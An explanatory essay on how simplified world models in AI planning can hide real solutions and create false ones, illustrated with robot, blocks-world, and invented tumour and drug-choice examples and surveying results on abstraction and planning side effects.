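# Simplified world models for AI planning: how coarse models exclude good solutions and create false ones

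## World models, planning and why models are simplified

A world model predicts what each action will do in each situation. People write some of these models by hand, as rules or equations, and computers learn others from data. An AI system plans by using the model to predict the results of possible courses of action, then proposes the course that scores best. This takes fewer resources than trying every course in the real world, and when the subject is a patient, it is often the only ethical option.

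A simplified world model always leaves things out. A tumour model, for example, may include the number of cancer cells but not how they differ. Such omissions make it possible to search for a plan, but they also cause two kinds of error. An excluded solution is a plan that would work in the world but fails in the model or cannot be expressed in it. A false solution is a plan that works in the model but not in the world. Both errors matter to anyone who might act on a machine's plan, such as a doctor with a computed drug schedule, and to the people who have debated online whether an AI could look for a cancer cure inside an idealised model.

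Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that living things use small working models of their surroundings, which they run in their heads before they act. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a perspective article from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Researchers use the term for both video generators and game-playing systems. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adopts the definition that is useful for planning, in which a world model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. The Shanghai article describes a world model as a compression of the world's state transitions under finite computing resources, which makes omission part of the concept.

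### The parts of a planning problem

Most of the vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of repeated choice under uncertainty. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) introduces it with an office robot that fetches coffee, collects mail and tidies a laboratory.

A state is everything the model records about the situation at one moment. The robot's state has six entries: which of five places it is in, how tidy the laboratory is on a five-point scale, and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee. An action is something the robot can do, such as moving clockwise or picking up the mail. A transition is a step from one state to the next, and the model assigns each transition a probability. An attempt to move to the next room might succeed nine times in ten and otherwise leave the robot where it was. Transitions also cover events that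 the robot does not cause, such as the arrival of new mail, which has a probability of 0.2 at each step in one version of the example.

The framework assumes that the present state contains everything about the past that helps to predict the future. Boutilier and colleagues point out that this is a property of the model, not of the system. If history matters, a modeller can include the relevant history in the state, but this makes the set of states larger.

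A goal is a state that the planner should reach, such as "the user has coffee". A reward is a number that measures how good each step was, which allows for degrees of success. A plan is a fixed sequence of actions, while a policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, so it can respond to what happens on the way. Early AI planning research mostly assumed that the starting point and every outcome were certain, in which case a plan does as well as any policy. But if moves can fail, a robot that follows a fixed plan may try to pick up the mail in the wrong room.

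Later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor, written γ, is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that still count, which is ten when γ is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99. When γ is 0.9, a reward forty steps away keeps about 1.5 per cent of its weight.

The planner is the procedure that searches the model for actions that reach the goal or score well. Chu and colleagues treat it as separate from the model. The policy, the reward and the discount factor use the model's predictions but are not part of it, and a weather simulator can be a good world model without a planner. The separation matters because a planner can search the model without error and still return a bad plan.

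To see how, take the value of a policy π, which is its average discounted total reward:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes. Because that average depends on the transition probabilities, every policy π has a value in the model, J_model(π), which uses the model's probabilities, and a value in the world, J_world(π), which uses the real ones. The planner can compute only J_model(π), but following the policy earns J_world(π) on average.

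If a model overstated every policy's value by the same amount, the best policy in the model would still be the best in the world. Errors in the model lead to worse choices when they change the order in which policies rank. The central definition in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper, is that two transition models are "exploitable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order. When one of the transition models is the real one, a planner that compares those two policies in the other model will pick the worse policy. This can happen even when the reward is exactly right. Planners also go wrong when the reward is misspecified, but that is a separate problem with its own literature.

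### Ways to leave things out

The most obvious way to shrink a model is to drop variables. To illustrate movement, Boutilier and colleagues keep only the robot's location and the presence of mail, which cuts 400 states to 10. The smaller model is adequate for planning about mail, but it omits coffee, so a planner using it can't find a plan for fetching coffee, however long it searches.

A modeller can also keep a variable and merge its values. This is an abstraction, a mapping from a fine model to a coarse one that treats several fine states as one. Suppose the five levels of tidiness are merged into two, with levels 0 to 2 counting as "untidy" and levels 3 and 4 as "tidy". The tidying action raises the true level by one, so it produces a tidy laboratory from level 2 but not from level 0. The coarse model represents both starting levels as "untidy", so the modeller has to enter a single probability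 that tidying an untidy laboratory succeeds, and no value is right for both levels.

Longer time steps also save work, since a planner then has fewer decisions to make, but they lose the order of events within a step. If mail arrives during the same step in which the robot tries to pick it up, the robot may or may not end up holding it, and the model needs a convention for choosing the outcome. Such conventions can be badly wrong, as in Boutilier and colleagues' example of a glass of water on a table. Lifting either side of the table alone spills the water, but lifting both together does not. A model in which events happen strictly one after another predicts a spill in either order, so a planner using it would reject lifting both sides together, which is the sensible way to carry the table.

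A fourth method is to restrict the actions. AI planners often attach preconditions to actions, so that the search never considers, for example, picking up mail outside the mailroom. According to the survey, these preconditions are mostly a computational convenience, and they are harmless as long as the forbidden actions are useless. A modeller may also allow only a few options, such as a full dose of a drug or none, in which case the search cannot find any plan that needs half a dose.

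A simplified model can also replace chance with an average or most likely outcome. If it treats a move that works 90 per cent of the time as certain, it predicts that a route of ten moves takes exactly ten steps. But the chance that ten attempts in a row succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that a good compression keeps the physical and causal structure that control depends on and discards lighting, texture and sensor noise. This aim is reasonable but hard to achieve, because whether a detail matters depends on which plans are under consideration, and the modeller has to decide what to discard before the planner has found any plans.

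### An invented tumour

A small example shows how a reasonable omission produces both kinds of error. All the numbers in it are invented.

The coarse model describes a tumour only by its number of cells, which are assumed to be identical. The count starts at 10⁹. Each month the doctor either treats the patient or lets them rest. A month of treatment leaves 10 per cent of the cells, and a month of rest doubles them. The goal is to have no cells left.

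The planner finds that the best plan is to treat every month. The cell count falls to 10⁸, then 10⁷, and reaches one cell after nine months and a tenth of a cell after ten, which the modeller interprets as a cure. No other plan can do better in this model, because replacing a rest month with a treated one always makes every later count twenty times smaller.

(Even on its own terms the cure is a little too good, because a tenth of a cell is an average. If each cell independently has a one-in-ten chance of surviving each treated month, there is a chance of about 9.5 per cent that at least one cell survives all ten. One survivor that doubles every month makes a new billion in thirty months.)

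The fine model adds one fact. Among the billion cells are 1,000 that the drug does not affect, and these resistant cells double every month. Under the plan of treating every month, the two models give these counts:

| Month | Coarse model, all cells | Fine model, sensitive cells | Fine model, resistant cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 million | 1 million | 8,000 |
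| 5 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | about 1 million |
| 20 | none | none | about 1 billion |

In the fine model, the tumour has about a million cells, all resistant, in the month when the coarse model predicts a cure. By about month 20 it is back at its original size and the drug no longer has any effect. If the fine model is right, the coarse model's best plan is a false solution.

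For the first three months the models' totals differ by less than 1 per cent, so the coarse model would have seemed excellent when checked against scans. The error arises because the coarse state no longer contains everything that matters about the past. The coarse model treats all tumours of a million cells as the same state, even though one that has been treated for three months includes 8,000 resistant cells and an untreated one, with the original proportion of one in a million, would include about one.

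Now suppose that sensitive and resistant cells compete for space and nutrients, so that the resistant ones grow only 1.4-fold a month, instead of doubling, as long as there are many sensitive cells. Keeping sensitive cells alive then helps to delay relapse. Suppose the doctor treats just enough to halve the tumour and hold it at that size. If the drug's monthly effect spreads evenly over the days, that takes about nine days of treatment at first and then roughly seven days in every thirty, with more later on. The resistant cells now need some 38 months to become the clear majority. After that they grow faster, and the tumour is back at a billion cells at about month 40. This schedule doubles the time to relapse and uses less of the drug for most of that time. Oncologists have tried schedules based on this reasoning in real patients.

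A planner using the coarse model can never choose this schedule, because the model predicts that it never cures anyone, while treating every month does so in ten months. With monthly steps, the planner could not represent the schedule at all, since seven days in thirty is neither a treated month nor a rest month. Both problems exclude the schedule, and neither a faster computer nor a better search method would fix them.

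The fine model can also be wrong. If the competition assumption is false and resistant cells double regardless of the cells around them, the tumour that the doctor held at half size returns to a billion cells at about month 20, the same time as under continuous treatment. The patient gains no time and carries some 500 million cells for most of that period, whereas continuous treatment would have brought the total down to about 42,000 at its lowest. The half-size schedule would then be a false solution created by the fine model's extra detail.

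Some details also matter far more than others. If the tumour began with 10,000 resistant cells instead of 1,000, relapse under continuous treatment would come at about month 17; with 100, it would come at about month 23. A tenfold error in this hidden count therefore shifts relapse by about three months, while the difference between doubling and 1.4-fold growth shifts it by twenty.

Even with a perfect model, the planner still needs a score to choose between schedules. If it scores one point for each month before relapse, with a monthly discount factor of 0.99, relapse at month 20 is worth about 18 points and relapse at month 40 about 33. With a factor of 0.9, the values are 8.8 and 9.9, so doubling the patient's time before relapse raises the score by only 12 per cent.

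### What detail costs

Although omissions can be dangerous, including every variable is impractical because each one multiplies the number of states. Suppose a model records the size of each cell population on a scale of 100 levels. One cell type gives 100 states, two give 100 × 100, or 10,000, and ten give 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰. A computer that examined a billion states a second would need about 3,000 years to visit them all.

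The number of transitions grows with the square of the number of states, because a model that lists them in full needs, for each action, a probability for every pair of a present and a next state. For the office robot, that means 100 probabilities per action with 10 states and 160,000 with all 400. Finer time steps also increase the number of possible plans, because each plan contains more choices. Forty monthly choices between treatment and rest allow about 10¹² plans, while weekly choices over the same period allow more than 10⁵².

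These counts describe the worst case, in which a planner goes through every possibility. Much of the survey by Boutilier and colleagues concerns ways to avoid this by exploiting the fact that most actions affect only a few variables. Moving the robot, for example, does not change the coffee request. Using this structure can make much larger problems solvable, though how much larger depends on the problem. Running a detailed model forward once also takes little computation. Following ten cell populations through one treatment schedule takes ten running totals and a few lines of arithmetic. The computation becomes impractical when a planner has to compare very many schedules from very many possible starting points.

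A more detailed model also needs more data, which extra computing power cannot supply. The coarse tumour model has one starting count and two rates. The fine model adds the number of resistant cells, their growth rate when alone and their growth rate under competition. A scan that measures only total tumour size cannot show any of these at the start of treatment, when one cell in a million is resistant.

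### Why a complete model is out of reach

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that no amount of computing power or data would let an agent model its world without omissions. The standard theory of rational choice places the decision-maker outside its environment, like a person playing a video game, who could in principle hold the whole game in mind. But a real agent is part of the world it acts on and is smaller than that world. A model of the world in every detail would have to include the agent in every detail, and therefore the model itself.

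This argument is not conclusive, because a short description can specify something very large, as the rules of chess specify every possible game. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that an agent might know the true physics and starting conditions of its world and still be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. This makes little difference to planning. A planner needs the consequences of each action, so even with an exact description of the world, it has to simplify the calculation. A correct law doesn't help a doctor choose a dose if the patient would die before the calculation finished.

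Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) state the size argument mathematically in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They consider environments that can run any computer program and in which each small region changes according to its immediate neighbourhood. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white squares, each of which changes according to its eight neighbours. An agent in such an environment is a program that runs on a finite patch of the grid. They prove that, from the agent's perspective, it faces a decision problem with infinitely many states, only partly visible to it, however large the patch is. The infinite grid is an assumption. They take it to be clear that the physical world is also bigger than any agent in it, and do not try to prove it.

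Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton make a more practical claim, which they call the big world hypothesis, that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment and can neither perceive the full state nor represent the best action for every state. Such an agent could not represent the best policy even with infinite data, according to a summary of one of Javed's talks, Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023).

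*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on agents that face tasks they have not trained for, sets out Javed and Sutton's reasons for doubting that more computing power would remove the need for simplified models. Better computers come with better sensors, and finer measurements are harder to predict. Better computers also lead to more capable agents, whose behavior a model then has to cover. A model that assumes nearly random moves may predict a beginner at the board game Go well enough, but a model of AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, has to reproduce a complicated policy.

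The thesis contrasts this with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and co-authors. They observe that large neural networks trained on different data come to represent things in increasingly similar ways, and suggest that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The thesis does not choose between the hypotheses, which conflict less for planning than they appear to. Networks with similar representations may all leave out the same thing, and a shared statistical model of tumours could be very good without containing the number of resistant cells in a particular patient. Javed and Sutton also limit their claim to many problems, not all. The rules of Go fit in a few lines of code, so a planner for Go can have an exact model, though it still cannot search every game.

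How much an agent loses by having a small computing budget depends on the task. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that for some tasks, every policy within a smaller computing budget does arbitrarily worse than the best policy within a larger one. It also describes cases in which a policy with the smaller budget matches the best one on every training task but fails on longer tasks. These proofs show that such tasks exist, but not that dosing a tumour is one of them.

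In practice, people work with models at several levels. A doctor thinks about tumours and doses, a biologist about cells, a chemist about molecules, and each moves to a finer description when the coarse one stops working. Demski and Garrabrant list how to use such multi-level models among the unsolved problems in their field. Standard probability theory does not adequately explain when an agent should switch to the more accurate model, or what it should do when models at different levels contradict each other.

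## How dropped facts hide real solutions and create false ones

An abstraction is a function f that maps each fine state to one coarse state. Dropping a fact is a special case in which f deletes that fact, so fine states that differ only in it map to the same coarse state. Srivastava, Russell and Pinto (2016) use this definition in *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions* to work out how dropping facts affects plans.

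The function f determines how the coarse model describes a situation, but the modeller still has to decide what each action does in that model. Suppose a glass partition with no opening divides an office into a west half and an east half. A hall has a door into the west half, and the east half has a door into a storeroom. The fine model has four states, one for each place a robot can be. The coarse model merges the two halves into a single state, "office". The robot can enter the storeroom from the east half but not from the west half, so it is unclear whether the coarse model should include a step from the office to the storeroom.

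### Keeping every possible step, or only the certain ones

An over-approximation contains the step, because it keeps a coarse step whenever at least one of the merged fine states allows it. A model built this way loses no real plan. Suppose a real plan takes the robot through the fine states x₀, x₁ and so on up to xₖ, where it reaches the goal. Each of these moves is possible, so the coarse model contains a step from f(x₀) to f(x₁), another from f(x₁) to f(x₂), and so on. Together these steps form a coarse path from the start to the goal, so the plan also works in the coarse model. (The coarse model must still be able to express the goal. If the goal depends on a dropped fact, the argument fails.)

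Coarse models create false plans by joining steps that are each possible alone but not in sequence. In the example, the coarse model contains a path from the hall to the office to the storeroom. Each step is possible from some position in the room where it starts. But a robot that enters the office from the hall is in the west half, and the glass blocks it from reaching the storeroom door in the east half.

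An under-approximation keeps a coarse step only if every merged fine state allows it and leads to the same coarse state, so it leaves out the step from the office to the storeroom. Suppose a plan in this model passes through coarse states s₀, s₁ and so on up to sₖ, which satisfies the goal. The robot starts in one of the fine states merged into s₀. The first action works from all of them and leads to s₁, the second works from everywhere in s₁ and leads to s₂, and so on, so the robot reaches the goal after k steps. The model therefore adds no false plans. But it also contains no plan for getting from the office to the storeroom, even though a robot that starts in the east half could get there in one step.

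The proof for over-approximations assumes that the planner accepts a plan if at least one predicted outcome reaches the goal. A stricter planner accepts a plan only if every predicted outcome reaches the goal. Any plan it accepts will work, because the outcomes predicted by an over-approximation always include the true one. However, it may reject plans that would have worked, as happens with an under-approximation.

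Most models have neither guarantee. To build an over-approximation, a modeller has to list every outcome an action could have in any of the merged situations, including outcomes nobody has thought of. To build an under-approximation, the modeller has to check that the listed outcome follows in all of them. People who write models by hand usually list the outcome they expect, but in some of the merged situations something else happens instead. The model then isn't an under-approximation, because the listed outcome doesn't always follow, or an over-approximation, because it omits an outcome that can occur. Similarly, learned models may lack outcomes that never occurred in their training data, and they may extend a pattern to situations where it doesn't hold. A model with neither guarantee can produce both kinds of error at once, as the coarse tumour model in the previous section did.

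### A robot arm that cannot reach the block

Srivastava and colleagues study these errors in the blocks world, an old test problem in which a robot rearranges blocks on a table. Planners usually receive the problem in a language descended from STRIPS, an early planning program. A state is a list of facts. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the facts it adds or removes.

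In the standard description, the preconditions for picking up a block are that the gripper is empty and nothing is on top of the block. The effect is that the gripper holds the block. A real arm also needs a collision-free path to the block, and whether one exists depends on the position of the robot's base, the shapes of the arm and the blocks, and how the gripper grasps the block. The standard vocabulary cannot express these geometric conditions.

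Srivastava, in *Safe Goal-Directed Autonomy and the Need for Sound Abstractions*, illustrates the result with a crowded table. No block sits on another, so every block meets the standard model's preconditions for being picked up, but the arm can grasp blocks only from the side and most are out of reach. A planner using that model may produce a plan to pick up a block behind several others. This plan is a false solution, and a robot that tries it may hit whatever is in the way. The standard model would be correct for a gripper thin enough to slip between neighbouring towers, or for a magnet hanging from an arbitrarily high ceiling, provided the table had room for all the blocks.

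The robot can also make the problem worse each time it puts a block down, because that block may obstruct its path to another. Whether it can reach a block therefore depends on where it put earlier ones, and the coarse state does not record the geometry needed to work this out. The coarse tumour model had a similar gap because it did not record past treatment.

Srivastava gives two reasons not to fix this by assigning each pickup a probability of success. First, the model would have to list every possible outcome, and an arm moving through a room might knock over any subset of the movable objects. With 20 objects, there are more than a million subsets. Second, the model would still exclude plans that a more accurate model allows. If a pickup succeeds in half of all arrangements, a planner that requires a reliable plan will reject it even when the path to this particular block is clear. The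 sepsis planner in the next section also uses probabilities for merged states.

### A gripper that may be empty

Dropping geometry gave the robot plans it could not carry out. Srivastava and colleagues also describe a case in which dropping a single fact leaves no reliable plan. They start with a small block-moving model that they assume is accurate, where the "place" action moves a block to a new location only if the gripper is holding that block. They then drop the fact that records whether the gripper is holding the block.

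In the accurate model, picking up a block and then placing it always moves it. The coarse model doesn't record that the gripper holds the block after a pickup, so "place" may either move the block to the new location or leave it where it was. Because no action is guaranteed to move any block, a planner that requires a guarantee finds no plan for even the simplest task.

If the planner interprets the uncertainty more leniently, the same model creates a false solution instead of excluding a real one. A planner that accepts any plan with at least one successful outcome can skip the pickup and "place" the block, because one of the listed outcomes has the block at its destination. The robot then opens an empty gripper over an empty spot on the table.

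Srivastava and colleagues call an abstraction Markovian if the coarse result of an action does not depend on how the robot reached the coarse state. They prove that an abstraction is not Markovian exactly when some sequence of actions leads only to fine states in which one of the outcomes the coarse model predicts is impossible. Picking up the block is such a sequence here, because once the gripper holds the block, "place" cannot leave it where it was, but the coarse model still predicts that it might.

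### Outcomes that the robot can choose

Sometimes a coarse model lists several outcomes for an action because it has dropped something that the robot controls. In the accurate model, the robot also chooses which side to approach from. If it places a block from the left, the gripper ends up to the left of the block's location. Srivastava and colleagues drop the facts that distinguish left from right, so "place" again has two outcomes, with the gripper on the left or on the right.

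Suppose the goal is to have the block at a given location with the gripper on its left. The robot can reach this goal easily because it can always approach from the left, but a planner that treats the side as a matter of chance finds no guaranteed plan. The correct model lists both outcomes and marks them as the robot's choice. Computer scientists call this *angelic* nondeterminism. In the more common *demonic* kind, a plan has to succeed whichever outcome occurs.

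The consequences of choosing the wrong interpretation differ between the two examples:

| Dropped fact | What determines the outcome | If the planner treats the outcome as its choice | If the planner must allow for either outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the gripper holds the block | Whether the robot picked it up earlier | Accepts a plan to place a block that the robot never picked up | Finds no guaranteed way to move a block |
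| The side from which the arm approaches | The robot's choice during the action | Finds the correct plan | Finds no guaranteed way to finish on the left |

Suppose a coarse medical model predicts that a month of treatment will shrink a tumour by either 50 or 90 per cent (both figures are invented). The doctor can choose between these outcomes if they differ because the model left out the dose, but not if they differ because it left out resistant cells. The list of outcomes looks the same in both cases, so the modeller has to record which omission caused the difference.

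Srivastava and colleagues give a general method for writing such models. For each choice the robot could make, the modeller works out which outcomes are possible across all the merged states. The robot can choose a set of outcomes, but not which outcome in the set occurs. They prove that the resulting model is always an over-approximation.

The method can be impractical. To describe how placing one block obstructs others, the modeller would have to work through the geometry for every location where the robot might put it, and a real arm has too many possible locations to list. Treating obstruction as chance is no better, because the model then allows blocks to obstruct one another in a circle, and no plan is guaranteed to succeed. The compromise is to mark obstruction as an effect that the coarse model leaves undetermined. The model then includes only what an action is certain to achieve,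 and a separate geometry program works out the rest for each proposed plan, in a repair loop like those described in a later section.

### Which facts a modeller can safely drop

Srivastava and colleagues also prove that dropping facts is safe if the coarse model keeps every fact that appears in an action's preconditions. These include conditions on individual effects, such as "if the gripper holds the block, the block moves".

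If the merged states agree on every fact an action depends on, the action adds and removes the same facts in all of them. Those states also agreed beforehand on every fact the coarse model keeps, so they still agree on those facts afterwards. Each action therefore has a single coarse outcome, which is correct for every merged state. This makes the coarse model both an over-approximation and an under-approximation, so for any goal it can express, it neither loses real plans nor adds false ones.

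In the blocks world, a modeller could drop the colours of the blocks, because no action depends on colour. The modeller has to keep the fact that the gripper holds a block, and also has to keep the arm's geometry, because a real pickup depends on that geometry. In the invented tumour example, the modeller would have to keep the resistant cells, because the drug's effect depends on how many there are.

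The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, the modeller can drop the approach side, even though it is part of a precondition, by marking the outcomes as the robot's choice. But the condition is hard to satisfy in a complicated system, where most facts affect the result of some action. Srivastava reports that the conditions under which an abstraction stays Markovian "appear to be rare".

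### Using a false plan as an outline

Some planners drop preconditions on purpose and treat the resulting plan as an outline. *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* (Sacerdoti, 1974) introduced this method in ABSTRIPS, a modification of STRIPS. The planner first solves a version of the problem with few preconditions. It then restores some of the missing ones. This usually leaves gaps in the plan, so the planner searches for actions to fill them. It repeats this process until every precondition is back.

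Dropping a precondition can only make more actions possible, so a plan that works in full detail still works at every coarser level, and the method loses no real solution. Yang, Tenenberg and Woods prove a similar result in *Abstraction in Nonlinear Planning* for planners that leave the order of some actions open. If a detailed solution exists, so does a coarse one with a similar structure, so the planner can skip much of the search without missing a solution.

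A good outline can save a lot of work. If ten actions are available at every step, there are 100 million possible eight-step plans. An outline that splits the task into two independent four-step halves leaves only 10,000 possibilities for each half, or 20,000 in all.

But some outlines have no valid completion. Suppose the robot in the invented building can also reach the storeroom through a yard, and the office door locks behind anyone who enters from the hall. A coarse plan may send the robot through the office. Once the robot is inside, no extra actions can get it to the storeroom, although the yard route would have worked.

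Bacchus and Yang (1991), in *The Downward Refinement Property*, name the condition that rules this out. A hierarchy of models has the downward refinement property if, whenever a detailed solution exists, every coarse solution can be completed without going back to choose another. Many hierarchies lack this property, but Bacchus and Yang also give conditions that guarantee it and that a program can check in a reasonable time.

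In a later paper, *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang calculate how much a planner loses when the property fails. They model the search as a tree in which each outline has B possible versions at the next level of detail, and the planner can refine each version further with probability p. They assume that these probabilities are independent and that the planner can fill each gap without disturbing the others.

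If p is 1, the planner never has to go back, and abstraction brings its full benefit. Abstraction also works well when p is below 1/B, because most bad outlines fail within a few levels, before the planner has done much work on them. It works worst when p is between 1/B and 1, because a bad outline can then survive several rounds of refinement before it fails. With n levels, the work in this range grows by a factor of roughly (pB)ⁿ⁻¹. In a hypothetical case with ten versions of each outline (B = 10), p = 1/2 and four levels, the factor is 5³, or 125.

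Real hierarchies tend to fall in this middle range, because B is usually large. In experiments with ABSTRIPS and with AbTweak, the planner of Yang and colleagues, abstraction made search more efficient only in hierarchies where the planner could complete most outlines, and it sometimes made search slower in the others. Bacchus and Yang also find that a hierarchy usually works better if outlines become easier to complete at the more detailed levels, because the planner then finds most dead ends early.

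### Short plans that leave all the work undone

Even if a planner can complete an outline, the outline may not make the problem any easier. Bergmann and Wilke, in *Building and Refining Abstract Planning Cases by Change of Representation Language*, show this with three yes-or-no facts, which we can picture as switches. The planner can flip:

- switch 1 only when exactly one of switches 2 and 3 is on;
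- switch 2 only when switches 1 and 3 are in the same position;
- switch 3 only when switch 1 or switch 2 is on.

All three switches are off at first, and the goal is to have only switch 3 on. With 0 for off and 1 for on, the solution takes five steps: 000 → 010 → 110 → 111 → 101 → 001.

If the coarse model leaves out switch 3, the start and the goal look identical, so the shortest plan is to do nothing. If it leaves out switch 1 or switch 2, the planner can flip switch 3 at once, so the shortest plan has one step. Each of these plans leaves the planner with the original five-step problem. Whichever switch is left out, there is also a longer coarse plan, of three or four steps, that would divide the problem into manageable parts, but most planners never find it because they look for the shortest plan first.

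Bergmann and Wilke also describe a task that nobody can simplify by dropping facts. A planner has to raise a counter from 0 to 8, one unit at a time. The counter's value is the only fact in the model, so dropping it removes the whole problem. Merging values works better. If 0 to 3 count as "low", 4 to 7 as "medium" and 8 to 11 as "high", the coarse plan goes from low to medium to high, which splits the eight steps into two groups of four.

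Their program, PARIS, turns detailed plans that have already worked into outlines for new problems. This avoids the useless short plans, because each outline comes from a real solution. But a person has to supply the coarse vocabulary and the rules that connect it to the detailed one, and an outline that worked for an old problem may still fail for a new one.

### An automatic method with both guarantees

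In *An Automatic Sound and Complete Abstraction Method for Generalized Planning with Baggable Types*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe a program that, for a limited class of problems, builds coarse models that neither hide real solutions nor create false ones. They believe it is the first automatic method to do so. It is designed for generalized planning, in which one policy has to solve a family of similar problems.

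The program replaces individual objects with counts. Suppose a room contains many balls, some of which belong in room A and the rest in room B. The detailed model tracks every ball, while the coarse model records only how many balls with each destination are in each room. The solution is to push the balls for room A there one at a time until none remain, and do the same for B. This rule works for any number of balls.

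Dong and colleagues prove that a policy solves the coarse problem if and only if its detailed version solves every problem in the family. In their terms, the abstraction is both sound and complete. The theorem covers policies that the counts can express, and it has several requirements:

- The objects in each group must be interchangeable, with the same properties and the same goals.
- No fact or action may involve two objects of the type that the program is counting. This rules out the usual blocks world, where one block sits on another, and also any model in which one block obstructs another.
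- No action may change any count by more than one.

Coarse problems can still be hard to solve. The authors note that no algorithm can decide, for every problem of this kind, whether a solution exists, so their solver sometimes fails to find a solution that exists. In their tests, the program built each coarse model within seconds on average, even in a domain whose detailed versions had hundreds of millions of possible actions. But with limits of 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory, the solver finished only six of the 17 reported entries, some of which cover 20 problems each. It ran out of memory on a problem with eight balls, two grippers and two rooms.

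Both guarantees concern how well the coarse model matches the detailed model, not how well it matches the world. If a detailed tumour model omits resistant cells, a perfect abstraction of it omits them too.

### Harm that the model does not record

All these guarantees are only about whether a plan reaches its goal, and a plan that does can still cause harm along the way. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) defines a side effect as any change a plan causes in the real world that the goal did not explicitly call for.

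They give the example of a robot truck that leaks oil as it drives to a factory. The oil blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon but does not hinder the truck. If the model covers only the truck's movements, no precondition involves oil, so a modeller who follows the rule of Srivastava and colleagues can leave oil out. The coarse model still correctly predicts which routes reach the factory, but it gives the planner no reason to avoid the animals' paths or clean up the oil.

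If the model records oil, the planner can take it into account. Klassen, McIlraith and other colleagues had already tested several ways of doing this. One is to choose the plan that changes the fewest facts. Another is to list goals that other agents might have and choose the plan that makes the fewest of them impossible. In the truck example, the robot can improve the result by cleaning a few squares of the map on its way. The researchers wrote these models by hand and made sure to include the relevant facts and the other agents' possible goals.

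Klassen and colleagues argue that learned models could increase the risk. In the past, the same people often wrote both the model and the goal, and doing so made them think about the relevant part of the world. Someone who uses a learned model may not know which facts it contains, or may expect the planner to apply common sense. But a learned model with a large vocabulary may also record side effects that its user never considered, so a planner could avoid them.

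The paper therefore calls for researchers to build models that cover more effects than a particular goal requires. This conflicts with the main reason for simplifying a model, which is to keep only what the task needs. The paper also points out that standard planning competitions do not test for side effects, because the organisers assume that each model includes every relevant fact and that each goal covers everything people want.

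Another approach, which Klassen and colleagues take from earlier research on unknown preferences, is to generate several different plans and let a person choose. The person may know about effects the model cannot represent, although comparing plans takes time. For example, a tumour model that counts only cancer cells gives the same score to two drug schedules that leave the same number of those cells, even if one damages the patient's heart. If the planner offers both schedules, a doctor can reject the harmful one.

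## Treating different patients as one state: a sepsis treatment planner

The coarse models of Srivastava and colleagues list an action's possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Planners built from patient records usually need the probabilities too. When such a planner merges several kinds of patient into one state, it averages their outcome probabilities, and the average can be wrong for every patient in the group.

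Suppose a disease has two equally common types, A and B. Each type has its own drug, which gains the patient 1 point but costs a patient of the other type 1 point. A mediocre third drug gains everyone 0.2. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

| Drug | Type A patient | Type B patient | Merged state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Drug B | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Third drug | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

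A planner that uses the merged state picks the third drug and scores 0.2 per patient. Matching the drug to the type would score 1, but the planner cannot represent that plan because a policy gives only one action for each state. If nobody can tell the types apart, the third drug is the best choice. Even then, the merged model doesn't show that a test to distinguish the types could raise the score by up to 0.8 points per patient.

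The average also depends on the mix of patients. If 70 per cent have type A, drug A scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in the merged model, so the planner gives it to everyone, including the 30 per cent it harms. A model built from one hospital's records can therefore lead the planner to pick the wrong drug for a hospital with a different mix.

### How much merging can cost

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, work out how much a planner can lose in this way. They use the value of an action in a state, meaning the discounted total reward that follows if the planner takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. Suppose a modeller merges states only if, for every action, these values differ by at most e. The best policy in the merged model then loses at most

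2e/(1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy in the fine model, where γ is the discount factor.

The proof has three steps. First, replacing a state's action values with an average over its group shifts them by at most e, and this can happen again at each later step, so the total shift is at most e + γe + γ²e + …, or e/(1 − γ). Second, the merged model may overrate a poor action and underrate the best one by that amount each, so the action it selects can be worse than the best by up to 2e/(1 − γ). Third, the planner may make such a mistake at every step, so the discounted losses can add up to as much as 2e/(1 − γ)².

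With rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ). If e is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10, which is a useful guarantee. If γ is 0.99, the bound is 200, but the highest possible value is only 100, so the bound is useless. (Errors also build up over long plans when the model is wrong for other reasons, as a later section explains.) In the two-drug example, the values differ by 2, the full range of the rewards, so the theorem gives no useful bound there either.

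The bound describes the worst case, and merging states often reduces performance much less. Abel and colleagues tested merging on small artificial problems with a discount factor of 0.95. In one, an agent on a grid earns a reward by reaching the top row. Only its height matters, so merging each row into a single state doesn't reduce performance, however wide the grid is. In another, a taxi has to deliver passengers. Its performance held up as e rose to about 0.025, then dropped sharply because the merged states no longer contained the information the taxi needed to complete any delivery.

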